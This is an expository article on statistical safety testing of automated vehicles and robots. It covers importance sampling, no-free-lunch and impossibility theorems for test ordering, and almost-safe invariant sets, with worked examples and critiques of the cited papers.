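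Suppose the car in the next lane has a 0.0001 chance of cutting in at a given moment, and a cut-in would cause a crash 20% of the time. No other action is dangerous, so the car's criticality is 0.00002. If the simulator follows normal behaviour half the time and picks a dangerous action the other half, the car cuts in about half the time. A cut-in then multiplies the run's weight by about 0.0002, and staying in lane multiplies it by about 2.

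The tester can't look inside the car under test to calculate its chance of crashing, so Liu and colleagues calculate it for a model of a human driver instead. This model can be wrong, for example if the tested car has a weakness that human drivers don't share. Mixing in some normal behaviour reduces the effect of such errors. Liu and colleagues describe their proposal distribution as a weighted average of normal and critical behaviour, but the formula they print contains only the critical part, multiplied by 3,000, and isn't a probability distribution.

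Two years after the first version, Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to drive the surrounding cars, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the critical ones together, so the network learns only from situations where something could go wrong.

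The 2021 paper reports a speed-up of "multiple orders of magnitude" for simulated highway driving. The 2023 paper reports a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times for a real automated vehicle that drove on highway and urban test tracks among simulated cars. Each paper's baseline is the same traffic without adversarial changes, so the figures measure an improvement over random testing, not over another efficient method.

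A later application shows how much such a gain depends on the car's crash rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test site. They estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers. Citing earlier work, they also say that the method speeds up testing by orders of magnitude. But a car that crashes every 332 miles needs fairly few miles of random testing. Estimating its crash rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 33,000 miles. The same precision would take about 33 million miles for a car as safe as a human driver, so importance sampling could save the most testing for cars that rarely crash.

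The estimate also depends on the simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues base normal driving on real-world data and produce crashes by having simulated drivers occasionally overlook one of the six nearest cars. They adjust how often these errors occur until the mix of crash types resembles real crash statistics. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. This match is reassuring, but some of the agreement with crash records comes from the adjustment.

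### Proposals that learn from the state

The driving environment relies on a model that predicts which actions are dangerous. Delecki and colleagues instead train a neural network to learn which ones are. It takes the current state as input and outputs a bell curve from which the tester draws the next disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error.

Training starts with a network that imitates normal disturbances. In each round, the tester uses the network to generate new runs and compares each with an older run from a stored set. The new run replaces the old one with a probability of

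min(1, new run's weight/old run's weight)

The weights here include a smooth score for how close the run came to failure, because a strict pass/fail rule would give nearly all early runs a weight of zero. The tester then retrains the network to make it more likely to generate the stored runs. Over time, the stored runs come to resemble real failures in their natural proportions. The final estimate uses every run the networks generated, including those from training.

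Delecki and colleagues compared this method with random testing, a cross-entropy method that ignores the state, and an earlier reinforcement learning method. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial and ten trials per system. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true failure rate, which they estimated from ten million random runs.

| System (Delecki and colleagues) | Failure rate | Random testing | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposal |
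|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0000196 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 0.0000590 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0000223 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0.0000659 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The new method had the lowest error on all four systems. For the pendulum, it learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning. The cross-entropy method pushed in only one direction, and its estimate was about half the true rate. For the F-16, the new method increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft should have pulled up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

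Based on these errors, random testing would have needed roughly 0.9 million to 9 million runs to match the new method's precision, or 18 to 180 times as many as the new method used. This gain is large, but much smaller than the thousandfold gains reported for driving. The measured errors are also imprecise because they come from only ten trials. Random testing should be about equally precise for the pedestrian crossing and the F-16, since 50,000 runs contain about three failures in either case, yet its measured errors were 28% and 74%. The reference failure rates are uncertain too. Ten million runs of the pendulum contain about 196 failures, which gives a standard error of 7%, so the measured error of 6% could come largely from the reference value.

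### Keeping the weights bounded

A proposal that covers every failure can still give an estimate with infinite variance, as Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*. Suppose a disturbance follows a bell curve in real operation and all extreme values cause failures. If the tester draws from a bell curve less than about 0.7 times as wide, the weights of extreme cases grow so fast that the variance is infinite, wherever the tester centres the curve. Lorek and colleagues build q from several bell curves and constrain them to keep the variance finite. They add that finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of runs.

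A simpler safeguard is to draw a share α of the cases from the dangerous distribution and the rest from the reference distribution. Then q(x) is always at least (1 − α) p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), though the weights can still differ. With α = 0.9, the largest possible weight is 10. This wouldn't help in the example of the lost loads, since their weight is only 1.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a mixture to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. With a probability of at least 1 − β,

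p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

where Z is the importance-sampling estimate, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. A regulator could use this limit directly, because it holds for a finite number of runs and doesn't assume that the estimate follows a bell curve.

Dietrich and colleagues tried the limit on a car that has to brake behind another. They calculated a set of starting states that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 m/s², then tested a car that could only manage 3 m/s². About 0.85% of the starting states led to a collision, nearly all of them in a thin strip at the edge of the set. Once they knew where the strip was, they could sample it heavily, and the gap between their limit and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for random testing. This advantage can't last indefinitely,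 because some draws always come from outside the strip and count as zero. V therefore never reaches zero, and the square-root term eventually dominates.

The gain was much smaller for a simulated four-rotor drone with 12 state variables. After a million runs, the limit was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% with random testing, against a true rate of about 1.37%. The model of the failure region had missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the cases from it. Failure rates near 1% are also fairly high for testing a method meant for rare events.

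### How much a learned proposal adds

In *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025) at Chalmers University of Technology tested whether updating q during the test is worth the extra effort. They started from 44 real rear-end crashes on Swedish roads. They replaced the braking of the driver behind with a model and varied how long the driver looked away and how hard the driver then braked, which gave 1,005 combinations per crash. They simulated every combination with and without automated emergency braking, 88,440 simulations in total, so they knew the exact values each sampling method had to estimate.

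Those answers were the average reductions in impact speed and injury risk, and the share of crashes the system prevented (84.5%). These are averages over crashes rather than a failure rate, but the weighting method is the same. Yang and colleagues compared two fixed proposals with *active sampling*, which trains a machine-learning model after each batch of runs and uses its predictions to update q. One fixed proposal followed the real-world probabilities of each combination, and the other also favoured severe cases. They repeated each test 200 times.

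Active sampling had lower errors than both fixed proposals, except with few simulations, where all three performed about the same. But the advantage disappeared when Yang and colleagues added simple knowledge about crashes. If a driver who looks away for two seconds avoids a crash, a driver who looks away for one second and brakes at least as hard will avoid it too, so there is no need to simulate the second case. With 6,000 simulations, rules like this reduced the error of active sampling by 32% to 89%, depending on the quantity estimated. They helped the fixed proposals even more, and the better one then performed as well as active sampling. Sampling each of the 44 crashes separately also removed active sampling's advantage.

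Larger batches allow more simulations to run in parallel, but they give active sampling fewer chances to update q. Increasing the batch size from 44 to 132 simulations made little difference to the error, while increasing it to 440 raised the error noticeably. A tester with many computers might still prefer large batches, because the test can finish sooner even though it takes more runs.

These results come from a problem with only two variables besides the choice of crash, and 38.5% of the simulations without emergency braking ended in a collision. The rules also require that longer glances and weaker braking never make a crash less severe. A tester who doesn't know in advance which changes make a case more dangerous can't use such rules, and Yang and colleagues recommend active sampling instead. They suggest that other methods, such as Bayesian optimisation, may work better for finding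 extreme cases.

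## The case that no order of tests is best for an unknown system

Testers who search for failures or oversample dangerous cases start from a guess about where failures lie. The tester in the hand search guessed that collisions would lie close to near misses, and the guess was right because physical laws govern how cars move. A tester who knows nothing about the system has no grounds for such a guess. All test orders that never repeat a test do equally well when averaged over every system that could be inside the black box.

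An example with only three test cases for the braking car shows why. The lead car brakes gently in case A, moderately in case B and hard in case C. The car under test either passes or fails each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible systems, few enough to list in full. The last two columns of the table show at which test each of two orders finds its first failure.

| System | A (gentle) | B (moderate) | C (hard) | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B |
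|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | never | never |
| 2 | fail | pass | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | pass | fail | pass | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | fail | fail | pass | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | fail | pass | fail | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | pass | fail | fail | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | fail | fail | fail | 1 | 1 |

Both orders find their first failure at test 1 in four systems, at test 2 in two and at test 3 in one, and they find no failure in the remaining system. The other four orders give the same counts. Most engineers would start with hard braking, which is the quickest way to find a failure in system 4. But that order is slower for system 2, which is also in the table and collides only when the lead car brakes gently.

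The same holds when the tester uses near misses to choose the next test. Suppose each of three cases, A, B and C, can end in a collision, a near miss or a comfortable stop, which gives 27 possible systems. The tester runs A first, then moves to the neighbouring case B after a near miss or jumps to C after a comfortable stop. B ends in a collision in three of the nine systems where A is a near miss, and in three of the nine where A is a comfortable stop, so the near miss gives no information about B. The tester finds the first collision at test 1 in nine systems, at test 2 in six, at test 3 in four and never in eight. A tester who went to C after a near miss and to B after a comfortable stop would get the same counts.

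### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for search problems of any finite size. They studied optimisation, where a method looks for inputs at which an unknown function f has a low value. In a safety test, the inputs are the test cases and the values are the safety scores. Let Y(f, m, a) be the list of scores that method a collects in its first m tests of function f, and let Φ be any measure of performance calculated from that list, such as the lowest score so far. For any two non-repeating methods a and b, and any performance value v,

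Σ 1{Φ(Y(f, m, a)) = v} = Σ 1{Φ(Y(f, m, b)) = v}

where both sums run over all possible functions f. In words, method a reaches performance v on exactly as many functions as method b does.

This can be shown by counting the functions that assign one of r possible scores to each of M test cases. There are r^M of them. If a deterministic method runs all M cases on two functions and gets the same list of scores, it must have run the cases in the same order both times, so every case has the same score and the two functions are identical. Different functions therefore produce different lists, and since there are also r^M possible lists, each list occurs exactly once, whichever method the tester uses. A method that picks cases at random is a mixture of deterministic methods, so the result holds for it on average.

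Wolpert (2020) argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that it follows that any method loses to random search on as many functions as it wins, when each win or loss is weighted by its size. The table of eight systems shows the same balance between two fixed orders. The order A, B, C needs one test fewer than C, A, B on each of systems 2, 3 and 5. The order C, A, B needs two fewer on system 4 and one fewer on system 7, so each order has a total advantage of three tests.

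The ban on repeats is essential. A tester who runs A twice before B and C finds no new failures at test 2, and reaches the first failure at test 3 in two systems and at test 4 in one. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, proved that for any set of functions, a randomly chosen order without repeats is expected to do at least as well as a randomly chosen method that repeats tests. Their proof assumes that seeing more distinct scores never makes a method's performance worse. A well-designed method that repeats some tests can still beat random testing on particular systems. But a fair comparison should remove repeats from both methods, or one may win only because the other wastes runs.

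### When every order is equal

Few testers believe that all eight systems in the table are possible. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley identified exactly which smaller sets of systems still make all orders equal. Their sharpened theorem, as Igel and Toussaint state it in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, is that all non-repeating methods perform equally on a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*.

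Permuting a system means shuffling its results among the test cases. For example, swapping the results of A and C turns system 2 (fail, pass, pass) into system 4 (pass, pass, fail). A set of systems is closed under permutation if every shuffle of every member is also in the set.

Systems 2, 3 and 4 form a set that is closed under shuffling, because each has one failure and a shuffle can only move that failure to another case. If the tester knows that exactly one case fails but not which one, then whatever order they choose, they will find the failure at test 1 in one of these systems, at test 2 in another and at test 3 in the third.

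Now suppose the tester knows that harder braking is never safer. Only systems 1, 4, 7 and 8 remain possible. This set isn't closed, because shuffling system 4 can produce system 2, which has been ruled out. Order C, A, B now finds a failure at test 1 in all three systems that have one. Order A, B, C needs three tests in the first of these systems, two in the second and one in the third, for an average of two. The engineer's preference for hard braking is justified, but only because the tester knew enough to rule out the other four systems.

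If a set isn't closed, at least two methods must differ under at least one measure of performance. This guarantee is weak, as Marshall and Hinton observe, because it doesn't specify which methods differ or by how much. For instance, the orders C, A, B and C, B, A take equally long to find the first failure in the set of systems 1, 4, 7 and 8.

Two systems can be shuffled into each other exactly when they contain the same number of each result, so a closed set must include either all systems with a given number of failures or none of them. The eight systems fall into four groups, with zero, one, two and three failures. Combining these groups gives 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 255 non-empty sets of systems.

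The share falls extremely fast as the number of test cases grows. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, derives a formula for it. With eight pass/fail cases, the formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10⁷⁷, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. (The paper prints a figure far below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for this case, which doesn't match its formula.) A set of systems picked at random is therefore almost certain not to be closed. But testers don't pick systems at random, so this count alone doesn't show whether the systems they test form a closed set.

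### Knowing how many failures, and knowing where

Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to any assignment of probabilities to the systems in a set. They showed that all non-repeating methods perform equally if and only if functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability, so functions with different numbers of failures can have different probabilities.

Suppose a tester is fairly confident in the braking car and assigns these probabilities:

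| Number of failing cases | Systems | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 8 | 5% | 5% |

Whatever the order, the tester has a 25% chance of finding the first failure at test 1, 15% at test 2 and 10% at test 3. The tester knows a lot about how safe the car is, but this does not help them choose what to test first. The same is true if every case fails independently with a probability of 1%. The order of tests can help only if the tester knows something about where the failures are.

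Wolpert puts this in terms of how well a method is "aligned" with the probabilities of the problems it faces. If P(f) is the probability of function f, then

expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance of the method on f)

A method does well if it suits the functions that are likely to occur. For example, suppose exactly one of three cases, A, B and C, fails, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% respectively. Testing in the order A, B, C takes 1.5 tests on average to find the failure, while the order C, B, A takes 2.5. If the probabilities for A and C are swapped, the two averages are swapped as well.

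A tester therefore can't justify a method just by pointing out that real systems aren't all equally likely. In this example, systems aren't equally likely under either set of probabilities, yet the two sets favour opposite orders. Wolpert also proves a version of the theorem for methods compared over all possible probability distributions instead of all functions. If one method does better than another on some distributions, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest. To defend a method, its developers have to argue for particular probabilities, or at least for a class of systems on which the method works well.

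### How long the search takes

If all orders are equal on average, how many runs do they need? Suppose there are M test cases, of which k fail, and every arrangement of the failures is equally likely. For any non-repeating method, the expected number of runs up to and including the first failure is

(M + 1)/(k + 1)

To see why, write down all M cases in the order in which the method would run them. The k failures divide the M − k passes into k + 1 groups: those before the first failure, those between one failure and the next, and those after the last. Since every arrangement is equally likely, all groups have the same average size, (M − k)/(k + 1). The tester has to run the passes in the first group and then the first failure, which makes

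(M − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (M + 1)/(k + 1).

With M = 10,000 cases and k = 9 failures, every non-repeating order takes an average of 10,001/10 = 1,000.1 runs to find the first failure. Drawing cases at random with repeats allowed would take an average of 10,000/9, or about 1,111 runs.

This is the formula given earlier for random testing without repeats, but here it applies to far more methods. Random testing averages 1,000.1 runs on every system with nine failures because the tester shuffles the tests. A fixed order could find a failure in its first run on one such system and need 9,992 runs on another, where all nine failures come last, so it averages 1,000.1 only across all such systems. The number of runs also varies widely around this average. On about 39% of these systems, a fixed order would find no failure in its first 1,000 runs.

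The hand search took four runs to find one of three collisions among 76 cases. Shuffling the 76 scores among the cases in every possible way produces a closed set of systems. In a shuffled system, a high speed might produce a large gap, and two almost identical cases might produce completely different results. Across the whole set, the hand search needs 77/4 = 19.25 runs on average, the same as random testing, provided the tester has some rule for choosing a new case when the search gets stuck. The search saved 15 runs on the real car because the scores fell steadily towards the collisions, a pattern that shuffling removes.

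### The impossibility theorem for safety testing

The no-free-lunch theorem starts from a function that gives each input one score. A safety test has more structure because the system moves through a series of states and the tester scores the resulting run. Weng and colleagues adapted the theorem to this setting in a 2022 preprint and its 2023 journal version. They describe their result as, to their knowledge, the first impossibility theorem in safety testing. The result applies only to same-coverage methods.

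The rule f takes the system from one state to the next. Their main assumption is that every possible f is equally likely if the tester has no prior knowledge of the system. They describe this as a formal version of the idea that "a robot can do anything".

For the braking car, the 34,476 states and nine lead-car accelerations used earlier give 310,284 combinations of state and action. Under this assumption, each combination could lead to any of the 34,476 states or to a collision, so the number of possible systems is 34,477 to the power of 310,284, which has about 1.4 million digits. In most of these systems, the gap and speeds jump about at random, and a lead car that speeds away is as likely to cause a collision as one that brakes hard. Real cars can't behave like this, and Weng and colleagues accept that their vehicle case study doesn't meet the assumption.

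Let g be a particular list of costs from m runs, such as "pass, pass, fail". For any two same-coverage methods T₁ and T₂ that choose their actions in advance of each run, the theorem states that

Σ P(g | f, m, T₁) = Σ P(g | f, m, T₂)

where the sums run over all possible systems f. Dividing both sides by the number of systems gives an average, so a tester who considers all systems equally likely has the same chance of seeing g with either method.

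Sampling efficiency is then equal too, provided the stopping rule depends only on the costs so far. The chance that testing stops after exactly m runs is the total probability of all lists of costs that first satisfy the rule at run m, and each of these probabilities is the same for both methods. Such a rule could be to stop at the first collision, at the tenth, or when the share of failing runs has settled. The argument doesn't directly cover a rule such as "stop when the importance-sampling estimate is precise enough", because the weights in that estimate also depend on which cases the tester ran.

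### How the proof works

Weng and colleagues treat a complete run as the output of a single function whose input is the test case. They assume this function is equally likely to be any function from test cases to runs, but that assumption needs separate justification when a run lasts more than one time step.

The proof then counts how many functions produce a given list of runs. Let |V| be the number of test cases and |O| the number of possible runs. (The letters stand for the sets, and the bars for their sizes.) A function assigns one of |O| runs to each of |V| test cases, so there are |O|^|V| functions in total. Suppose the method's first test case produces a particular run. That fixes the function's output for one input and leaves it free for the other |V| − 1, so the number of functions that fit is

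|O|^(|V| − 1)

The count is the same whichever test case the method starts with. The method then chooses its next case, possibly based on the result. Because this case is new, all |O| runs are still possible for it, and equally many of the remaining functions produce each one. Observing one run therefore divides the number of remaining functions by |O|. Weng and colleagues repeat this argument to show that |O|^(|V| − m) functions produce a given list of m runs, whatever the method.

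In the table of eight systems, |V| is 3 and |O| is 2, so "fail" at test 1 fits 2² = 4 systems, "pass, fail" fits 2¹ = 2 and "pass, pass, fail" fits 2⁰ = 1.

The preprint and the journal version both print a different expression for the number of functions that fit the first run:

|V|^(|O||V|)/|V|

For three test cases and two possible runs, this expression equals 243, but only eight functions exist. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the argument only requires a count that doesn't depend on the method, and neither the incorrect expression nor the correct one does.

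The last step is to go from runs to costs. Different runs can have the same cost. If the tester records only collisions, a near miss and a comfortable stop both count as a pass. Weng and colleagues therefore count the systems that produce a list of costs by adding up the counts for every list of runs with those costs. In the example with 27 systems, "pass, fail" can come from a near miss followed by a collision or from a comfortable stop followed by a collision. Each of these fits three systems, which gives the six systems found earlier. The total doesn't depend on the method because none of the counts added together do.

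The proof covers deterministic systems, where the same test case always produces the same run. Weng and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to systems with random disturbances if the tester also treats every possible distribution of those disturbances as equally likely, but they only sketch the argument.

### Why successful searches are not counterexamples

Weng and colleagues don't dispute that search and importance sampling often beat random testing in experiments. They argue that these results don't contradict the theorem, because it is about an average over all possible systems and the systems in the experiments follow a specific design.

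Weng and colleagues give the example of AV-FUZZER, a search tool for testing automated vehicles. Its developers reported that it needed fewer runs than adaptive stress testing to make a car running the Apollo driving software collide. Weng and colleagues argue that choosing Apollo meant the comparison was no longer black-box in their sense. AV-FUZZER may well be better for Apollo, but for every system on which it finds a collision sooner, the full set contains shuffled systems on which it is slower. They similarly argue that no state or action is dangerous in itself. Hard braking is dangerous for some followers, but the full set contains others for which hard braking is safe and gentle braking is dangerous.

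This defence means that no experiment on an actual car can contradict the theorem, since every actual car has a specific design. Experiments can't confirm it either, and Weng and colleagues say an exact empirical proof would be difficult because truly arbitrary systems are rare. The theorem is mathematical, so it doesn't need experimental support, but how much it matters to someone testing a real system remains an open question.

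Weng and colleagues formally define a "black box" as a system whose possible behaviours are all equally likely. They say that this agrees with the description by Corso and colleagues, in which the tester doesn't use the system's internals. But not knowing how a system works is different from considering every behaviour equally likely. A regulator who has never seen a car's software still knows that the car can't jump 40 m between two measurements. Wolpert, by contrast, stresses that the no-free-lunch theorems are not an argument for assuming equal probabilities, and uses the theorems to find out what a method's success depends on.

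Both readings rule out the claim that a testing method is more efficient for every system. They allow the narrower claim, made by most advocates of search and importance sampling, that their method needs fewer runs for a particular kind of system. The developers of such a method then have to state what they assume about that kind of system, for example that similar test cases lead to similar runs.

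## The case for comparing safe regions when methods cover different cases

The impossibility theorem applies only to methods that can reach the same test cases. If one tester's lead car only brakes and another's only cuts in from the next lane, they test the car in different traffic, and one may be harsher than the other. Weng and colleagues argue that the number of runs can't show which is harsher. They propose comparing the starting states from which the car stays safe against each tester.

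### Why run counts stop working

Testers that cover different cases may not all reach the same stopping point, so their run counts can't always be compared. For example, the earlier tester who never braked harder than 3 m/s² would never have reached a first collision.

Run counts can mislead even if both testers cause collisions. Suppose the car collides in one of every 20 braking runs and one of every 60 cut-in runs. The braking tester then needs a third as many runs to find a collision, but only because the car handles braking worse than cut-ins. An engineer looking for faults in how the car handles cut-ins would learn nothing from the braking tester.

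### Why force and failure rates give unreliable rankings

Testers often rank one policy as more aggressive than another if its actions are more forceful, such as harder braking by the lead car, or if a larger share of runs fail against it. Weng and colleagues require that, under any such ranking, a car that is safe against the more aggressive policy is also safe against the less aggressive one. Neither ranking always meets this requirement, and when one doesn't, a regulator who runs only the harsher test can't rely on the result in milder traffic.

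The braking car shows how force can mislead. Suppose the follower copies the lead car's deceleration half a second later, however hard or gently the lead car brakes. If the lead car brakes to a stop at b m/s², the final gap is

g + (v_L² − v_F²)/(2b) − 0.5 v_F

where g is the starting gap and v_L and v_F are the starting speeds of the lead car and the follower. A negative result means a collision.

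| Starting state | Lead car brakes at 6 m/s² | Lead car brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Follower 25 m/s, lead car 24 m/s, gap 18 m | Stops 1.4 m behind | Collision |
| Follower 20 m/s, lead car 21 m/s, gap 5 m | Collision | Stops 1.8 m behind |

From the upper starting state, the follower passes the harder test but fails the gentler one, because it starts faster than the lead car and gentle braking gives it more time to catch up. Weng and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a simulated walking robot, which withstood a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell over at 10.

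Failure rates can mislead because they don't show which starting states lead to failure. Suppose a car crashes from 40 of 100 starting states against policy A and from 15 against policy B, but five of those 15 were safe against A. Policy A has the higher failure rate, but a regulator who approved the car for the 60 states that were safe against A would have approved five from which it crashes against B. In Weng and colleagues' driving tests, a car stopped safely against the policy with the highest failure rate but crashed from the same starting state against a policy with less than half that rate.

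### Almost-safe sets

Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) wanted a description of safety that would show which states are dangerous. In *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, they use an idea from control theory called an *invariant set*, which is a set of states that no run leaves once it has started inside. If the set contains no collisions, a car that starts in it never collides.

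Staying inside the set is a stronger condition than avoiding a collision. A test run may last only ten seconds, and a car can end it without a collision but in a state from which it will crash a second later. If the run ends inside an invariant set, the car will stay inside it indefinitely. The set must also exclude collisions, because states from which a collision is inevitable can themselves form an invariant set, as Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*.

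Testers can rarely establish exact invariance with a finite number of runs, since the next run might be the first to leave. *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (2019) therefore uses "almost-invariant" sets, and Weng and colleagues take a similar approach. In their definition, a set Φ is *almost safe* against a testing policy if it contains no failure states and

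P(the run leaves Φ) ≤ ε

for a starting state drawn at random from Φ. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 equally likely starting states, runs from at most 100 of them may leave the set. If the tester plans actions in advance instead of using a policy, the probability covers both the starting state and the actions.

A small ε limits the risk in one run, but not in a series of runs. Suppose a set contains 100 equally likely states. Runs from 99 of them stay in the set and end in the hundredth state, and runs from the hundredth end in a collision. The set is almost safe at ε = 0.01, yet every car that starts in it collides by the end of its second run. Weng and colleagues say they aim to find where a system would remain safe indefinitely with high probability, which requires more than a small ε.

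The result also depends on which variables the state includes. In the two-car example, both cars start at 20 m/s and 15 m apart, the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower stops 5 m behind it. Half a second into this run, the gap is 14.25 m, the lead car has slowed to 17 m/s, and the follower is about to brake. If the tester starts a new run from that gap and those speeds, the follower needs another half second to react, and it collides. A set that excludes this starting state must also exclude the original one, because the original run passes through it. Recording whether the follower has already reacted would distinguish the two situations, but it would add another variable to the state.

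### How many clean runs are enough

To check a proposed set, the tester draws N starting states from it independently and runs the policy from each. Suppose the set isn't almost safe, so more than a share ε of runs would leave it. The chance that a single run stays inside is then below 1 − ε, and the chance that all N stay inside is below (1 − ε)^N. The tester wants to limit the chance of accepting such a set to β:

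(1 − ε)^N ≤ β

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln β. Since ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

| Largest acceptable share of runs that leave (ε) | Clean runs needed for β = 0.05 | Clean runs needed for β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 88 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 917 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 9,206 |

Making β 500 times smaller only triples the number of runs. Reducing ε has a much larger effect, because the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε. For β = 0.05, the number of runs is about 3/ε, with the same factor of three as in Koopman and Wagner's calculation for taxis. The size of the set doesn't matter, so 917 clean runs are enough for a thousand starting states or a billion.

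β is the chance of accepting a set that is not almost safe. It isn't the probability that an accepted set is bad, which also depends on how many of the sets that testers propose are bad. Weng and colleagues called the approach "Bayesian" in 2021, but the derivation doesn't use any prior probabilities.

The check also rejects many sets that meet the definition. A set that 0.5% of runs would leave is almost safe at ε = 0.01, but its chance of passing the check, which requires 917 clean runs in a row, is 0.995^917, or about 1%. A set has at least an even chance of passing only if fewer than about 0.08% of runs would leave it. A regulator may welcome this strictness, but a failed check is weak evidence that the set is unsafe.

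### Ranking policies by their safe sets

Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the almost-safe sets for policies 1 and 2, found with the same system and the same ε. Weng and colleagues call policy 1 *more aggressive* if

Φ₁ ⊂ Φ₂

meaning that every state in Φ₁ is also in Φ₂, and Φ₂ contains others as well. If the sets are equal, the policies are equally aggressive. Apart from the tolerance ε, this definition guarantees what the rankings by force and failure rate could not: a car that is safe from some state against the more aggressive policy is also safe from there against the less aggressive one.

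The ranking is only a *partial order*, because two policies can be incomparable. Braking at 6 m/s² and braking at 3 m/s² are incomparable for the follower that copies the lead car. The first starting state in the earlier table is safe only against hard braking, and the second only against gentle braking, so neither safe set contains the other, and more testing won't change that. A tester who needs a policy at least as harsh as both could pick one of them at random before each run, since the car would then have to be safe against both.

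The order can change with the system under test. Suppose a different follower always brakes at 8 m/s², starting half a second after the lead car does. Its path doesn't depend on how hard the lead car brakes, but harder braking leaves the lead car further back at every moment. Any start that is safe against hard braking is therefore also safe against gentle braking, so hard braking is the more aggressive policy for this follower.

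If policy 1 is more aggressive, its failure rate should be at least as high as policy 2's, because the car is safe from fewer states. (Weng and colleagues write that a more aggressive policy "implies lower-risk", but their definition implies the opposite.) A higher failure rate doesn't mean that a policy is more aggressive, because the two policies may fail from different states.

### Mapping the largest safe set

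The definition requires the tester to know the almost-safe sets. A given set is easy to check. If a maker claimed that its car is safe whenever it starts more than 30 m behind the lead car, a regulator could test that claim with 917 runs. But the tester rarely knows which set to propose, and most guesses fail. Weng and colleagues therefore search for the largest set that passes.

The states are usually too numerous to treat one by one, so the method covers them with a grid of *neighbourhoods*. Each neighbourhood contains all states within a distance δ of its centre, with a separate δ for each variable. The braking car has 34,476 starting states in steps of 1 m and 1 m/s. Neighbourhoods that extend 2.5 m and 2.5 m/s to either side of their centres reduce these to 10 × 5 × 5 = 250. The tester starts runs only from the centres and then proceeds as follows:

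1. Begin with all the neighbourhoods as the candidate set, and start a run from a randomly chosen centre.
2. If the run ends in a collision, remove the centres that earlier runs have linked to states along its path. Start the next runs from the remaining centres closest to that path.
3. If the run leaves the candidate set without a collision, add a neighbourhood around the new state and record the link to it.
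4. If the run changes nothing and no states from failed runs are waiting for a test, count it as clean. Any change to the set resets the count to zero.
5. Stop after N clean runs in a row, where N comes from the zero-failure bound.

The grid can miss dangerous states inside a neighbourhood whose centre is safe. For example, one neighbourhood is centred on a gap of 12.5 m with both cars at 22.5 m/s. From there, if the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², the follower that copies it stops 1.25 m behind. The same neighbourhood includes a gap of 12 m with both cars at 25 m/s, from which the same braking leads to a collision. A smaller δ reduces such errors, and the map approaches the true safe set as δ shrinks to zero. But with three variables, halving δ for each multiplies the number of neighbourhoods by eight, and with twelve variables, by 4,096.

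Weng and colleagues reduce the work by starting runs only near the edge of the candidate set. If the gap can change by at most 2.5 m between two measurements, a car well inside the set has to pass through a border zone before it can leave. They estimate that this reduces the computation for a grid of n points from the order of n² to n log n, though n still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The shortcut requires a limit on how far the state can jump between measurements, which a tester who believes that "a robot can do anything", as in the impossibility theorem, can't assume.

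Weng and colleagues tried the mapping method in 2021 on two simulated robots moving in a plane. Each used a collision-avoidance controller whose safe region is known in theory. The state had six variables, and they refined the grid in stages from one needing four neighbourhoods to one needing at least 250,000. The measured safe region was smaller than the theoretical one in places, particularly where the robots were heading towards each other. The theory assumes continuous control, but the controllers updated only ten times a second, so the robots needed more room.

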